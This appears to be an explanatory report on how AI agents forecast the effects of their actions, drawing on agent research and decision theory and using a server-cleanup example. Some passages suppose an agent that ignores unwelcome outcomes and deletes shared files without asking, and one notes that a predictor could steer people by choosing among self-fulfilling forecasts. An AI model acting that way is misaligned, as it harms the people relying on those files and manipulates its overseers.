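Twenty-five people is a small sample, but the second experiment makes the finding more credible. The equivalent on the server is to look up what happened the last fifty times someone deleted a similar directory. Forecasters call this reference class forecasting, and its main difficulty is deciding which directories count as similar. Directories untouched for fourteen months may generally be safe to delete, but not if they hold tables for a report.

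### Why a detailed story feels likelier

Deleting "old-runs" might break another program. For example, a monthly job might look for its tables, find none, and break. The second event is one way the first can happen, so it can't be more likely. In general, P(A and B) ≤ P(B).

People often break this rule. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, asked 245 students to estimate the probability of a disaster in the following year. Half considered a flood somewhere in North America that would drown more than 1,000 people, and the others considered an earthquake in California that would cause such a flood. The geometric mean of the estimates, which limits the influence of very high answers, was 2.2 percent for the flood and 3.1 percent for the earthquake and flood.

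The same error appeared in a similar test at a 1982 congress on forecasting, even though most of the 115 participants were professional analysts. Some considered a complete break in diplomatic relations between the United States and the Soviet Union, and on average gave it a probability of 0.14 percent. Others considered both that break and a Russian invasion of Poland, and gave the combination 0.47 percent.

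Tversky and Kahneman think that people find it more natural to estimate how likely the flood would be if the earthquake happened. That probability is much higher, and it raises their estimate for the whole story. Another test supports the importance of a causal link. When 115 students read about a man chosen at random, 58 percent thought he was more likely to be over 55 and have had a heart attack than to have had a heart attack. When the age described a second, unrelated man, only 29 percent made the corresponding error.

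The same habit makes careful plans look safer than they are. A plan is one story made of plausible steps, but it can fail in many unlikely ways, none of which makes a convincing story. If 30 independent things each have a 1 percent chance of ruining a plan, the chance that at least one of them will is 1 − 0.99³⁰, or about 26 percent. Someone who imagines them one at a time could reasonably dismiss each one and still badly underestimate the total risk.

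Asking for more detail doesn't reliably help. *Making Detailed Predictions Makes (Some) Predictions Worse* (Kelly, 2015) analyzed 415,960 predictions that 10,895 people made about 724 professional sports games. People who made detailed predictions did worse on some of their other predictions. I don't know of a reason to expect language models to share this weakness, but anyone who reads a model's forecast can still mistake detail for accuracy.

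### Written look-ahead in language models

When an agent writes out the consequences of an action in its reasoning, the same model proposes the action, predicts what will follow and judges the result. An omission in its understanding of the server can therefore affect all three steps. For example, if the model hasn't considered that other people use the server, it may propose a deletion, predict no harm and find nothing wrong with that prediction.

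Written reasoning also keeps no record of the situation outside the text. A simulator of the server would store free space as a number and update it after every step. A model writing about the same plan might write that compression frees 60 GB and then, three sentences later, continue as if 120 GB were available. No program would flag the contradiction, and nothing in the writing process forces the text to match the real server.

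One reply is that a language model may have learned enough about the world to serve as its own simulator. *Imagine-then-Plan* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the formal basis for this view. In a text environment, the next situation is itself text, and a language model assigns probabilities to the next piece of text given everything before it. Given a situation s and an action a, it can therefore compute p(s′ | s, a), the probability that the next situation is s′, as a world model does.

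The argument shows that a language model has the right form to be a simulator, but the quality of its predictions depends on what it has learned. A model can know about deletions in general without knowing about the reporting job on this server. It may also know something and fail to write it down when it matters.

### Imagine-then-Plan

Liu and colleagues' experiments help with the question of knowledge. Despite its name, their system uses explicit simulation, because its "imagination" is a separate language model that they trained on expert runs and on the agent's own attempts. At each step, the agent does the following:

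1. It chooses how many steps to look ahead, which can be zero.
2. The policy proposes an action, the world model predicts the next situation, and the two alternate until they reach that horizon.
3. The agent reviews the imagined sequence for progress and possible conflicts, then chooses a real action.

In the simpler version, the policy receives no extra training. In the trained version, it first learns to imitate expert actions and to predict a useful horizon. The training label for each step is the horizon with the highest score, which is how probable that horizon makes the expert's action, minus a penalty for every imagined step. Reinforcement learning then rewards success and penalizes both real and imagined steps.

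The table gives success rates in percent for agents built on Qwen3-8B, a small open model. A ReAct agent reasons in writing before each action. RAP uses the same language model as both policy and world model, in separate runs guided by a tree search.

| Agent | ALFWorld (household tasks) | WebShop (online shopping) |
|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 19.29 | 18.62 |
| RAP | 28.57 | 12.40 |
| Imagine-then-Plan, policy not trained | 41.43 | 25.25 |
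| Imitation of expert runs, no look-ahead | 70.71 | 52.30 |
| Imagine-then-Plan, trained | 88.57 | 68.10 |

Using the language model as its own simulator helped in the household game but hurt in the shop. The same happened with the two other small models that Liu and colleagues tested. General knowledge is enough for a model to work out that a cup will be in the cabinet after someone puts it there, but not what a particular shop has in stock.

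Using a larger world model didn't make up for missing training either. The simpler version of the researchers' system did noticeably worse with DeepSeek-V3.2 as its world model, which they hadn't trained on ALFWorld, than with either of two far smaller 8-billion-parameter models. After reinforcement learning, most of that difference disappeared.

The trained version's lead is harder to interpret because the plain imitation baseline had no reinforcement learning, so the results don't separate the benefit of looking ahead from the benefit of reinforcement learning. Without reinforcement learning, the trained version's success rate in ALFWorld fell from 88.57 to 71.42 percent, barely above the baseline.

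The best fixed horizon in ALFWorld was three steps. Predicted facts became less accurate with each step, and beyond three steps this loss outweighed the benefit of predicting further ahead.

### Learning the form of foresight without the accuracy

*Internalizing the Future* describes an agent that writes a block of text before each action, containing an imagined course of events, a few keywords, an assessment and its confidence of success as a percentage. The researchers tested this on questions that require searching Wikipedia and on problems from the AIME, a mathematics contest for strong high-school students.

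The researchers first tried the obvious method, fine-tuning a model on examples of such blocks. The 2-billion-parameter model used the format correctly 99.86 percent of the time in the search tasks, but its average score there was 37.4 percent, compared with 38.2 percent after ordinary fine-tuning. Two other small models also gained almost nothing. The paper calls this the format-capability gap.

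One question was who threw the overalls in Mistress Murphy's chowder. The fine-tuned model predicted, with a stated confidence of 100 percent, that a search would supply the answer directly. The same response included a complaint about not getting the right results.

The proposed remedy is to teach prediction before teaching the format:

1. In mid-training, which comes between general pre-training and training for particular tasks, the model reads a large collection of agent runs. At random points, the researchers insert a summary of what happened later in the run and another model's estimate of the chance of success. The model has to produce this summary from the earlier part of the run alone.
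2. In fine-tuning, about 4,000 search runs and 2,000 mathematics runs teach it to write its predictions in the required format.
3. In reinforcement learning, it earns rewards for solving the task, for keywords that later turn up in the real run, and for realistic confidence.

The reward for confidence is I − (q − I)², where q is the stated confidence and I is 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. An agent with a 60 percent chance of being right earns 0.24 on average if it states 95 percent, and 0.36 if it states 60 percent. The average reward is always highest when the stated confidence equals the true chance of being right.

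The next table compares versions of the model after reinforcement learning. The version in the last row was trained with the special rewards from the third stage, and the others were trained with ordinary ones.

| Mid-training | Writes foresight | Search, % correct | Mathematics, % correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | No | 46.1 | 28.0 |
| Ordinary | Yes | 47.0 | 28.0 |
| With summaries of the future | No | 45.2 | 27.8 |
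| With summaries of the future | Yes | 49.1 | 28.4 |
| With summaries of the future, plus special rewards | Yes | 50.6 | 29.5 |

In search, writing foresight added 0.9 points after ordinary mid-training and 3.9 points after mid-training with summaries. We would expect this difference if the summaries taught the model something that the format alone did not. In mathematics, the gains were 0 and 0.6 points, too small to support a strong conclusion. A rival training method, which also teaches the model to predict the results of actions, reached 48.4 in search and 28.6 in mathematics without the special mid-training.

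These task scores measure the accuracy of the foresight only indirectly. A flat score could also mean that the model predicted well and ignored its predictions, or that the tasks required little foresight. The examples are more direct evidence, but they don't all favor the remedy. After mid-training with summaries, the model gave a more specific answer to the chowder question. It planned a second search in case the first was ambiguous and lowered its confidence to 90 percent. However, it misread the name as "Misty Murphy" and expected to find the answer in TV guides, although the line comes from an old comic song.

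Much of the text in these blocks also describes what the agent will do next, such as "search, then verify", which counts as planning by the test in the first section. A keyword such as "search" or "answer" would appear in almost any successful run, so the reward for correct keywords may partly reward safe guesses. Removing this reward lowered the search score only from 50.6 to 50.1.

### Shortening the reasoning to what matters

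*Dyna-Think* (2025) rewrites the long reasoning that DeepSeek-R1 produces before it acts, so that its simulation covers only the action the agent is about to take, and trains a smaller policy on the result. A second method first improves the model's predictions, by training it either to predict the next state or to write critiques, and then improves its actions.

The trained agent performed about as well as R1 on two sets of desktop-computer tasks, OSWorld and WindowsAgentArena, when each had several attempts and only the best counted. On average, the agent wrote half as much text as R1. This suggests that much of R1's reasoning was unnecessary for these tasks, although an agent that gets only one attempt may still benefit from some of it.

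Training on critiques improved the policy. A critique can focus on what is wrong with a step, much as Chae and colleagues' world model predicted only what a click would change. *Dyna-Think* also found that agents with better predictions performed better. That correlation doesn't show that the predictions caused the success, because a generally stronger model would probably be better at both predicting and acting. Che and colleagues' experiment with mismatched observations showed that an agent can gain a lot from prediction training without predicting better.

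### When wanting an outcome shapes the forecast

A person who wants a plan to work may picture the futures in which it succeeds and avoid picturing those in which it fails. This motivated prediction can happen without a false belief about any particular future, because the person either never considers the unwelcome ones or dismisses them as too unlikely to think about.

On the server, this can change the decision even if the agent's scoring rule stays the same. Suppose the true probability that someone still uses "old-runs" is 5 percent. The agent imagines many futures, drops some of those in which the files are in use, and estimates the probability from the rest.

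| Unwelcome futures dropped | Estimated probability | Delete | Compress | Ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.0% | 0.00 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| Half | 2.6% | 0.49 | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| Nine in ten | 0.5% | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.80 |

If the agent drops no futures, it asks the owner. If it drops half of the unwelcome ones, it compresses the directory, and if it drops nine in ten of them, it deletes the directory.

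It is hard to tell how much of people's optimism about plans comes from wishful thinking. For example, people underestimate how long tasks will take. They may imagine everything going smoothly and ignore how long similar tasks took before, or they may remember those tasks as shorter than they were. If faulty memory is the cause, they would also underestimate tasks they don't care about.

Language models can make similar errors without wanting anything, as WebDreamer did when it imagined clicks that the page didn't allow. Training can also encourage such errors. In the third stage of *Internalizing the Future*, the part of the text that chooses an action receives a bonus for higher stated confidence. This bonus alone would encourage optimism, so the method uses a separate reward for realistic confidence to limit it. A moderate bonus raised the search score from 49.1 to 50.6, but with a larger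 one the score was only 49.2.

One proposal is to separate predicting from choosing. While predicting, the decision-maker considers every future impartially, including the bad ones, and applies preferences only when choosing the next action. Later choices wait until the decision-maker knows more. The support for this as advice to people is mostly personal observation, but the method is easy to build into an agent. A separate run of the model receives the situation and the candidate action, but not the goal, and its forecast is recorded before anything scores it.

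Without the goal, the predictor has a harder time deciding what is relevant, and its forecast may describe irrelevant details such as log files and screen colors. A designer can reduce this problem by asking the predictor specific questions, such as "Which programs will fail?", without indicating which answer would be convenient. The predictor may still guess the goal from the action. *Internalizing the Future* also objects that separate simulators take extra computation and may not fit well with the policy.

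### Simulation and imagination compared

An agent can use imagined foresight to find possible consequences and explicit simulation to test them. Tversky and Kahneman warn about scenarios but consider them useful for stimulating the imagination and for establishing that something could happen. If the server agent writes "a scheduled job may read these files", it can then look up the schedule and run the job in a sandbox. If it hadn't written that line, it might have tested only the deletion in the sandbox, seen the free space increase, and stopped.

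| | Explicit simulation | A person's imagination | Written look-ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | Extra model runs, or the action's full running time in a copy | A few moments of attention | Little extra text: 3 to 19 percent more in *Internalizing the Future* |
| Coverage | Whatever the model or copy represents, up to the horizon | Anything the person can build from memory, but usually only a few scenes | Anything in the training text, but only if the model thinks to write it |
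| Typical error | Missing facts, and errors that build up or mislead the search | Unusual memories, missing details and plans that run too smoothly | Generic predictions, unjustified confidence and plans in place of predictions |
| What an outsider can inspect | The inputs, every predicted state, and the result of a rerun with one fact changed | What the person reports | The text, but not whether the decision depended on it |

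## Predicting an outcome that depends on the predictor

So far, this report has treated the server agent as separate from the world it predicts. The agent feeds an action into a model and reads off the result, much as someone playing a video game presses a button and watches the screen. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) contrasts such a player with a real agent, which is part of the environment it acts on. The server agent's forecasts depend partly on facts about itself, because copies of it may be running for other research groups, colleagues adjust to what they expect it to do, and its own later decisions affect how its plans turn out.

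### Three readings of "if I did this"

"What would happen if I deleted this directory?" can mean at least three things:

- On the evidential reading, the agent treats the deletion as a piece of news and asks what is likely given that news. In symbols this is P(outcome | a), an ordinary conditional probability.
- On the causal reading, the agent imagines changing only the action, leaves everything the action doesn't cause as it is, and follows the effects. The usual notation is P(outcome | do(a)).
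- On the logical reading, the agent asks what would follow if its decision procedure gave the answer "delete" in this situation. That includes what follows from the same answer in any copy that runs the procedure, and in the head of anyone who has correctly predicted it.

The evidential and causal readings can differ on an ordinary server. Suppose administrators' logs cover 1,000 old directories, 50 of which were still in use. The administrators usually knew which ones, so only one of the 500 directories they deleted was in use. A model trained on these logs learns that deletion does harm 0.2 percent of the time, which is true of the administrators' deletions. An agent that picks a directory without their knowledge faces a 5 percent risk. Under the scoring rule from the first section, deletion scores 0.96 at 0.2 percent and 0 at 5 percent. The agent therefore deletes the directory if it uses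 the logged rate, and asks the owner if it works out the effect of its own action. A careful evidential reasoner would also arrive at 5 percent by conditioning on its own ignorance, but logs rarely record what whoever typed the command knew.

### Newcomb's problem

In other cases the readings give different answers even when the agent has all its facts right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes the best-known one, Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969 and named after the physicist William Newcomb. An agent may take either an opaque box alone or both that box and a transparent one containing $1,000. Beforehand, a reliable predictor has put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it expected the agent to take only that box, and nothing if it expected the agent to take both.

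| | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected both |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Suppose the predictor is right 99 percent of the time, whichever choice the agent makes. On the evidential reading, taking one box is worth 0.99 × 1,000,000 = $990,000, and taking both is worth 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = $11,000. On the causal reading, the million dollars is already in the box or it isn't. If the probability that it is there is q, taking one box is worth 1,000,000q and taking both is worth 1,000,000q + 1,000, so taking both is worth $1,000 more for every q. On the logical reading, the answer depends on how the predictor works. If it ran a copy of the agent's decision procedure, the procedure's output determines both the prediction and the choice, and taking one box is again worth $990,000.

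The evidential and logical readings can be separated with a variant in which nobody examines the agent's procedure. The million is there if the agent contains a certain hardware part, which half of all agents have and which they can't inspect. Of the agents with the part, 99 percent take one box, and of those without it, 99 percent take both. Taking one box is still strong evidence that the agent has the part, but the procedure's answer can't change whether the agent has it.

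| Reading | The predictor runs the agent's procedure | The million depends on a hidden part |
|---|---|---|
| Evidential | One box | One box |
| Causal | Both boxes | Both boxes |
| Logical | One box | Both boxes |

Philosophers still disagree about which reading should guide a choice. Some defend taking both boxes because it gains $1,000 more whatever the opaque box holds. Others defend taking only the opaque box because people who do so leave richer on average. The dispute arises even with a weak predictor, since the evidential reading favors taking one box whenever the predictor's accuracy exceeds 50.05 percent.

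A copy of an agent predicts that agent well, and companies run many copies of one model, although nobody has built Newcomb's predictor. Two copies might play a prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs in Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Computer Scientists*. Each gets $2 if both cooperate and $1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets $3 and the other gets nothing. On the causal reading, defecting pays $1 more whatever the other copy does. On the evidential reading, if the two make the same choice with probability r, the expected payoff in dollars is 2r for cooperating and 3 − 2r for defecting, so cooperating is better when r is above 75 percent.

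*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) analyzes agents that predict their own actions along with their observations. Such an agent can treat its own choice as evidence of what similar agents will choose, which can lead exact copies to cooperate. Agents may be similar because they share a base model or because they found the same solution separately. Demski and Garrabrant consider a logical reading, in which an agent has full "logical control" over its exact copies but much less over agents that are merely similar. They leave open how to calculate how much less. This is a serious gap because two agents built on the same model usually have different instructions and have seen different things.

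### The five-and-ten problem

An agent that knows a lot about itself can go wrong even when there are no copies or predictors of it. In Demski and Garrabrant's example, a program has to choose between a $5 bill and a $10 bill, and its only goal is to maximize money. It has its own code and the code of its world, which pays out whatever the program takes. The program searches for proofs of statements of the form "If I take the $5, I get x, and if I take the $10, I get y." If it finds one in which x is larger than y, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10.

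With a long enough search, the program always takes the 5, even though its design looks safe. Let P be the statement "If I take the 5, I get 5, and if I take the 10, I get 0."

1. Assume that P has a proof. The search finds it, and because 5 is more than 0, the program takes the 5.
2. The world pays 5, so the first half of P is true.
3. The program doesn't take the 10, so "I take the 10" is false. In standard logic, an "if" statement with a false premise is true whatever comes after it, so the second half of P is true too.
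4. P is therefore true if it has a proof. The program knows its own code, so it can go through steps 1 to 3 itself and prove this.
5. According to Löb's theorem, from 1955, a system that can prove "if P has a proof, then P is true" can also prove P.
6. So P does have a proof. The program finds it and takes the 5.

Every statement the program proves is true, including "If I take the 10, I get 0." But that statement is true only because the program won't take the 10, so it is a mistake to use it to predict what the program would get by taking the 10.

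The program could instead search proofs from shortest to longest and act on the first one it finds about what each bill leads to. In this simple world it would take the 10. However, the misleading proofs are also short, and they hardly get longer when the world becomes more complicated. If the world reaches the same payouts through a long calculation, the program finds a misleading proof first.

Demski and Garrabrant use the example to show that a prediction about an action the agent won't take is hard to define, even when the agent knows everything about its world. They don't expect intelligent machines to lose $5 this way, and no server agent decides by searching for proofs.

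### Why a small probability is not enough

In an agent that uses probabilities, the same difficulty appears as a division by zero. The evidential formula is P(outcome | a) = P(outcome and a) / P(a), which becomes 0/0 if the agent is certain that it won't take action a. A natural reply is that no real agent should be certain of this, because hardware can fail.

Giving the action the agent doesn't expect to take a small probability makes the formula work, but the answer can still be absurd. Consider an agent that is almost sure it will take the $5. It thinks that only a hardware fault could make it take the $10, and that such a fault would lose the money nine times out of ten. It therefore expects 0.1 × $10 = $1 if it takes the $10, so it takes the $5. The result is the same whether the probability of a fault is one in a hundred or one in a billion, because that probability cancels out of the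 calculation. Uncertainty about the situation doesn't help much either. As Demski and Garrabrant note, an agent that is 95 percent sure it faces the five-and-ten problem can make the usual mistake within that 95 percent.

If the agent never takes the $10, experience won't correct the estimate. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* describes the same obstacle for agents that learn probabilities for mathematical statements.

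### Proposed repairs

One remedy is to make the agent occasionally take each action at random, at moments it can't foresee. Over many similar choices, it learns what the $10 is worth. Demski and Garrabrant object that an action can have different effects when it is a rare accident and when it is a habit. In their example, an applicant for a job as a security guard faces an interviewer who is an excellent judge of character. The interviewer may not foresee a single random theft, but will recognize someone who steals as a matter of policy. On the server, a simpler objection is that one random deletion can destroy the tables, so this kind of learning has to take place in a sandbox.

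*Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) describes a rule under which agents that rely on proofs are willing to defy any proof that they will take a particular action. If an agent choosing between $5 and $10 ever proved that it would take the $5, it would take the $10. That would make the proof's conclusion false, which can't happen in a sound system, so the agent can't rule out the $10 in advance.

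Another approach avoids reasoning about the agent's own action. In *5 dollars is better than 10 dollars*, the agent numbers its decisions. For each possible action, it considers a copy of itself that is identical except that it takes that action at the decision with that number. The copy built to take the $10 does take it, so the agent reasons from a true premise and can prove that this copy gets $10. A broader suggestion from 2026 is that an agent could model itself as if it were another agent, using whatever it already uses to simulate other people. People evidently do something similar, since a cook can picture a hand on a hot stove in detail while being nearly certain that it won't happen. The suggestion doesn't yet include a procedure or explain how an agent inside the world gets an outside view of itself.

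In Newcomb's problem, a designer would also have to specify whether the imagined predictor examined the altered copy or the original agent. If it examined the altered copy, the copy that takes one box finds the million. If it examined the original agent, the contents of the box are the same for both copies, and the one that takes both boxes does better. Using an altered copy therefore avoids the false premise, but the designer still has to choose between the logical reading (the first case) and the causal reading (the second).

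### Can an agent predict a choice it is still making?

The rule about defying proofs keeps an agent from being certain of its own choice. The philosophers Isaac Levi and Wolfgang Spohn go further and hold that an agent shouldn't assign any probabilities to the options it is choosing among, a thesis Levi sums up as "deliberation crowds out prediction".

Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, uses a bet to argue against assigning probabilities to the options an agent is choosing between. Suppose the server agent prefers asking the owner to deleting the directory, and someone offers it a bet that pays $10 if it asks. The agent can accept the bet and then ask, so any price up to $10 is acceptable. If the price an agent will pay reveals its probabilities, the agent must be certain that it will ask. But Levi also holds that an agent that is certain which option it will take isn't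 choosing between options. Deletion is then no longer an option, and the advice to choose the better option becomes meaningless because it rules nothing out. Levi avoids this result by giving up the probabilities. Spohn rejects them for a simpler reason. An agent picks the option it likes best, however probable that option was, so the probability doesn't affect the choice.

Rabinowicz, in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?*, replies that taking a bet on an action is different from performing the action. An agent that has any doubt about following through would be foolish to pay $10 for a bet that returns at most $10. A driver stuck behind a slow truck may likewise be willing to change lanes and accelerate, but not to accelerate alone. Levi answers that the agent controls the combination of betting and asking, so it has no room to doubt that one will follow the other.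 Rabinowicz accepts that bets can't measure these probabilities, because being offered a bet gives the agent a new reason to act, but concludes only that a probability isn't always the same as a betting rate.

James Joyce, another decision theorist, also rejected Levi's thesis. Hájek's *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction* rebuts many of the arguments for it and proposes several uses for the probabilities an agent assigns to its own options. Rabinowicz suggests a practical one, which is spending less time thinking about options the agent is unlikely to choose. MuZero's search does this by using the learned policy's probabilities to decide which moves to examine. So a program can store and use probabilities for its own options, and Levi doesn't deny this. The danger is in letting them affect an option's score, because the agent would then treat the fact that it rarely chooses an option as a reason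 against choosing it.

### Professor Procrastinate

Levi's thesis covers only the current choice, so it allows agents to predict their later choices. Many plans require such predictions. In a case that Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter discussed in 1986, Professor Procrastinate is invited to review a friend's book. The best outcome is for the professor to accept and write the review, and the second best is to decline so that someone else writes it. The worst is to accept and never write it. If the professor accepted, this worst outcome would happen, although nothing would prevent the professor from writing the review. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019) credits Holly Smith with the original version, from 1978.

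Possibilists think the professor should accept, because accepting is part of the best course of action available. Actualists think the professor should decline, because declining leads to a better result given what the professor would really do after accepting.

Actualists argue that possibilist advice can lead to disaster. A friend who knows the professor well would recommend declining, and someone who is too afraid of flying to board a plane shouldn't buy a ticket. Possibilists reply that the friend may have good reason to recommend declining even if the professor ought to accept. They also object that actualism lets people's own faults excuse them. In an extreme case, a murderer will kill ten people tomorrow unless he kills one today. Actualists have to conclude that he should kill one today, although he is free to kill nobody.

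Jackson and Pargetter, who are actualists, think the answer depends on which options are being compared. The professor ought to decline when the options are accepting and declining, but ought to accept and write when the options are complete courses of action. Nobody can both decline and accept, but a professor who accepted and wrote would have violated neither requirement, because "if I accept, I won't write" would then have been false. Baker, in *Knowing Yourself*, finds that ordinary moral judgments support both sides and concludes that those judgments are inconsistent.

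A planning program plans like a possibilist if it assumes the best available action at every later step, and like an actualist if it simulates what its own policy would do next. Suppose the agent in the server example knows about the reporting job. Compressing "old-runs" and then changing the job to read the compressed files scores 0.9. Compressing the directory without ever changing the job breaks the job and scores 0.9 − 3 = −2.1. Asking the owner scores 0.8.

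| Chance that the agent changes the job | Compress | Ask |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| 97% | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| 90% | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| 50% | −0.60 | 0.80 |

Compressing is better only if the agent is at least 97 percent likely to finish. It might not finish, because its session could end or because it replans after every step and could turn to something else. A forecast should use the likely continuation, whatever the answer to the moral question. The best continuation is still worth computing, because it shows the agent what to secure in advance. Smith later proposed that an agent can do something in the future only if wanting now to do it would result in its being done. The server agent can meet that condition by putting both changes into one script that undoes the first if the second fails.

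### Forecasts that change their own outcome

An agent's forecast of its own choice can also give it a reason to choose differently. In the story "Death in Damascus", a man will die if he and Death are in the same city tomorrow, and Death, a reliable predictor, has already foreseen where he will go. As the man leans towards Aleppo, it becomes more likely that Death will be there, so Damascus looks better. Once he leans towards Damascus, the reverse happens. Rabinowicz uses the story to show that the probabilities an agent assigns to its own options can influence its deliberation.

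Forecasts that other people read can have the same effect. Say the server agent announces a probability f that the disk will be full by Monday, and colleagues clear out more files the higher f is. The true probability after the announcement is then

g(f) = 0.6 − 0.5f

With no warning, the probability is 60 percent. If the agent announces 60 percent, the probability falls to 30 percent, and if it announces 30 percent, the probability is 45 percent, so both forecasts are wrong. If g(f) is the probability after the agent announces f, an accurate forecast must satisfy f = g(f), which makes it a fixed point of g. Here g(f) = 0.6 − 0.5f, so f = 0.6 / 1.5 = 40 percent. Repeatedly correcting the forecast also converges on 40 percent, through 60, 30, 45, 37.5 and 41.25 percent, because each error is half the size of the previous one. If colleagues reacted more than twice as strongly, each correction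 would overshoot by more than the last, but the agent could still solve the equation directly.

Some reactions leave no accurate forecast, and others leave several:

| Colleagues' reaction | True probability of a full disk | Accurate forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| They delete more files the higher the forecast is | 60% minus half the forecast | 40% |
| They clean up only if the forecast is at least 50% | 80% below that point, 10% from there up | None |
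| They rush to save their own data if the forecast is at least 50% | 10% below that point, 90% from there up | 10% and 90% |

The second row resembles a case in *Embedded Agency* where someone has to map an unfinished road, but the builders read every map and then build the road somewhere else. The agent can avoid this problem by announcing a prediction for each reaction: 80 percent if nobody cleans up and 10 percent if people do.

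The third row is more worrying because a forecast of 90 percent would be accurate but would also cause the shortage. Scoring forecasts only for accuracy gives the agent no reason to prefer the harmless forecast, and the agent could even choose the harmful one if its other goals favor it. Demski and Garrabrant point out more generally that a powerful predictor can control people by choosing which of several self-consistent predictions to tell them. Their remedy is for people to decide in advance how they will respond. On the server, a quota on each person's storage would remove the harmful fixed point.

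### Models of the environment, the agent and both

These problems require different kinds of prediction, which the term "world model" tends to blur. Baltieri, Torresan and colleagues (2026), in *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems*, distinguish three:

- An environment model predicts observations for any sequence of actions. The server agent needs one to find out what deletion would do.
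- An agent model predicts actions for any sequence of observations. The agent needs one to estimate whether it will finish the second step of a plan.
- A joint model predicts the actions and observations that this agent and this environment will in fact produce together, such as next week's log.

A joint model can be much simpler than an environment model. In an example from Baltieri and colleagues, the environment hides a bit, 0 or 1. One action resets the bit to a random value, another leaves it alone, and after each action the agent gets a noisy reading of the bit. If readings are right 80 percent of the time, one reading of 1 after a reset makes the agent 80 percent sure that the bit is 1. A second and third matching reading, with the bit left alone, raise this to 94 and 98.5 percent. An agent could leave the bit alone forever, so a complete environment model has to distinguish infinitely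 many degrees of belief. But if the agent always resets the bit after leaving it alone once or twice, the joint model of agent and environment needs only five states.

They also define a restricted environment model, which covers only the actions the agent might take and returns an "undefined" symbol for all others. In the example, it has six states, five ordinary and one for "undefined". They prove that a joint model always contains enough information to construct the restricted model. It doesn't always contain enough to construct the complete one.

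This is a mathematical result about ideal models, but it applies directly to models trained on an agent's own logs. If the server agent has always asked before deleting anything, its logs can be enough to train an excellent joint model but contain nothing about what happens when it deletes without asking. The correct output for that action would be "undefined", but a trained network usually can't output that and returns a confident-looking prediction instead. An engineer therefore has to check separately whether the logs include the action in comparable situations.

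## Deciding when to simulate, when to act and when to ask

An agent that has a forecast can act on it, spend more effort checking it, or leave the decision to a person. If the agent knew the probability and value of every outcome, it could work out which option is best with a short calculation. The same calculation shows how accurate the agent's estimates need to be, which for dangerous actions is often more accurate than anyone can make them.

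### The threshold for acting

Suppose an action brings a benefit B and has a probability p of causing a loss L. On average it is worth B − pL. If the alternative is to do nothing, which is worth 0, the agent should act only if

B > pL, which means p < B/L

With B = 10 and L = 10,000, the threshold is one in a thousand. An agent that acts when the true probability is 1 percent gains 10 and loses an average of 0.01 × 10,000 = 100, leaving it 90 worse off on average. A forecaster that can distinguish 10 percent from 1 percent, but not 1 percent from 0.1 percent, is no use for this decision, however well it does on ordinary tests. Checking by experience is also slow, because it takes 2,995 trials without an accident to be 95 percent confident that the probability is below one in a thousand.

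The threshold drops further when a safer option achieves almost as much. If asking first brings the same benefit minus 1 for the delay, it is worth about 9, and acting immediately is better only when p is below about one in 10,000.

At such small probabilities, a mistaken assumption can matter more than the forecast. The agent might estimate a one in 5,000 chance that a deletion will do harm, assuming it has the right directory. If there is a 1 percent chance it has the wrong one, and deleting the wrong one does harm half the time, the total risk is about 0.5 percent. That is five times the threshold, and a better forecast for the right directory would hardly change it.

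### What a simulation is worth

A simulation is worth running only if its result could change what the agent does. Take a perfectly reliable one first. The agent runs it, acts if it shows no harm, and otherwise does nothing, which is worth (1 − p)B on average. Without the simulation, the agent gets B − pL when p is below the threshold and 0 when it is above. The simulation therefore adds

- p(L − B) when p is below B/L
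- (1 − p)B when p is above B/L

The agent should run the simulation if this amount is larger than the cost of running it. The next table again uses B = 10 and L = 10,000. Its last column is for a less reliable simulation, which flags 90 percent of harmful actions (its recall) and 5 percent of harmless ones.

| Probability of harm | Acting without a simulation | Added by a perfect simulation | Added by the less reliable one |
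|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 9.90 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 0.01% | 9.00 | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| 0.1% | 0 | 9.99 | 8.49 |
| 1% | −90 | 9.90 | 0 |
| 10% | −990 | 9.00 | 0 |

If a perfect simulation costs 1, it is worth running for any probability of harm from about 0.01 percent to 90 percent. The less reliable simulation is useful only near the threshold. At 1 percent it adds nothing, because the probability of harm after a clean result is still 0.106 percent, slightly too high to act. It also adds nothing at 0.001 percent, because a warning raises the probability only to 0.018 percent and the agent should still go ahead.

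Decision theorists call this quantity the value of information. It is harder to calculate when checking and acting use the same resources. *Tycho* (2026) describes an agent for the puzzle games of ARC-AGI-3 that has to test its model of each game within a small number of moves, which it can't undo. Close decisions also take more testing. *Dual-Frontier* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proves that the number of tests needed to show that one action beats another grows with the inverse square of the difference between them, so halving the difference quadruples the number of tests.

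Simulation is sometimes the wrong tool. *Towards a Belief-Based World Model for LLM Agents* (2026) gives the example of a driver who wants to change lanes but doesn't know whether a car is in the blind spot. A simulator may generate futures in which the blind spot is empty and the change is safe, but the driver has to look to find out whether a car is there now. Similarly, the server agent knows what deleting "old-runs" would do to the files, but it needs to find out who uses them.

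### Why irreversible actions favor waiting

Suppose an action has probability p of doing harm and brings a benefit B if it does none. If the agent can wait and learn for certain whether the action would do harm, waiting is worth (1 − p)B − d, where d is the loss from the delay. If the action is reversible, the agent can also act now and undo the action if it causes trouble. This is worth (1 − p)B − pR, where R is the loss from undoing it. Acting first is better when pR is less than d.

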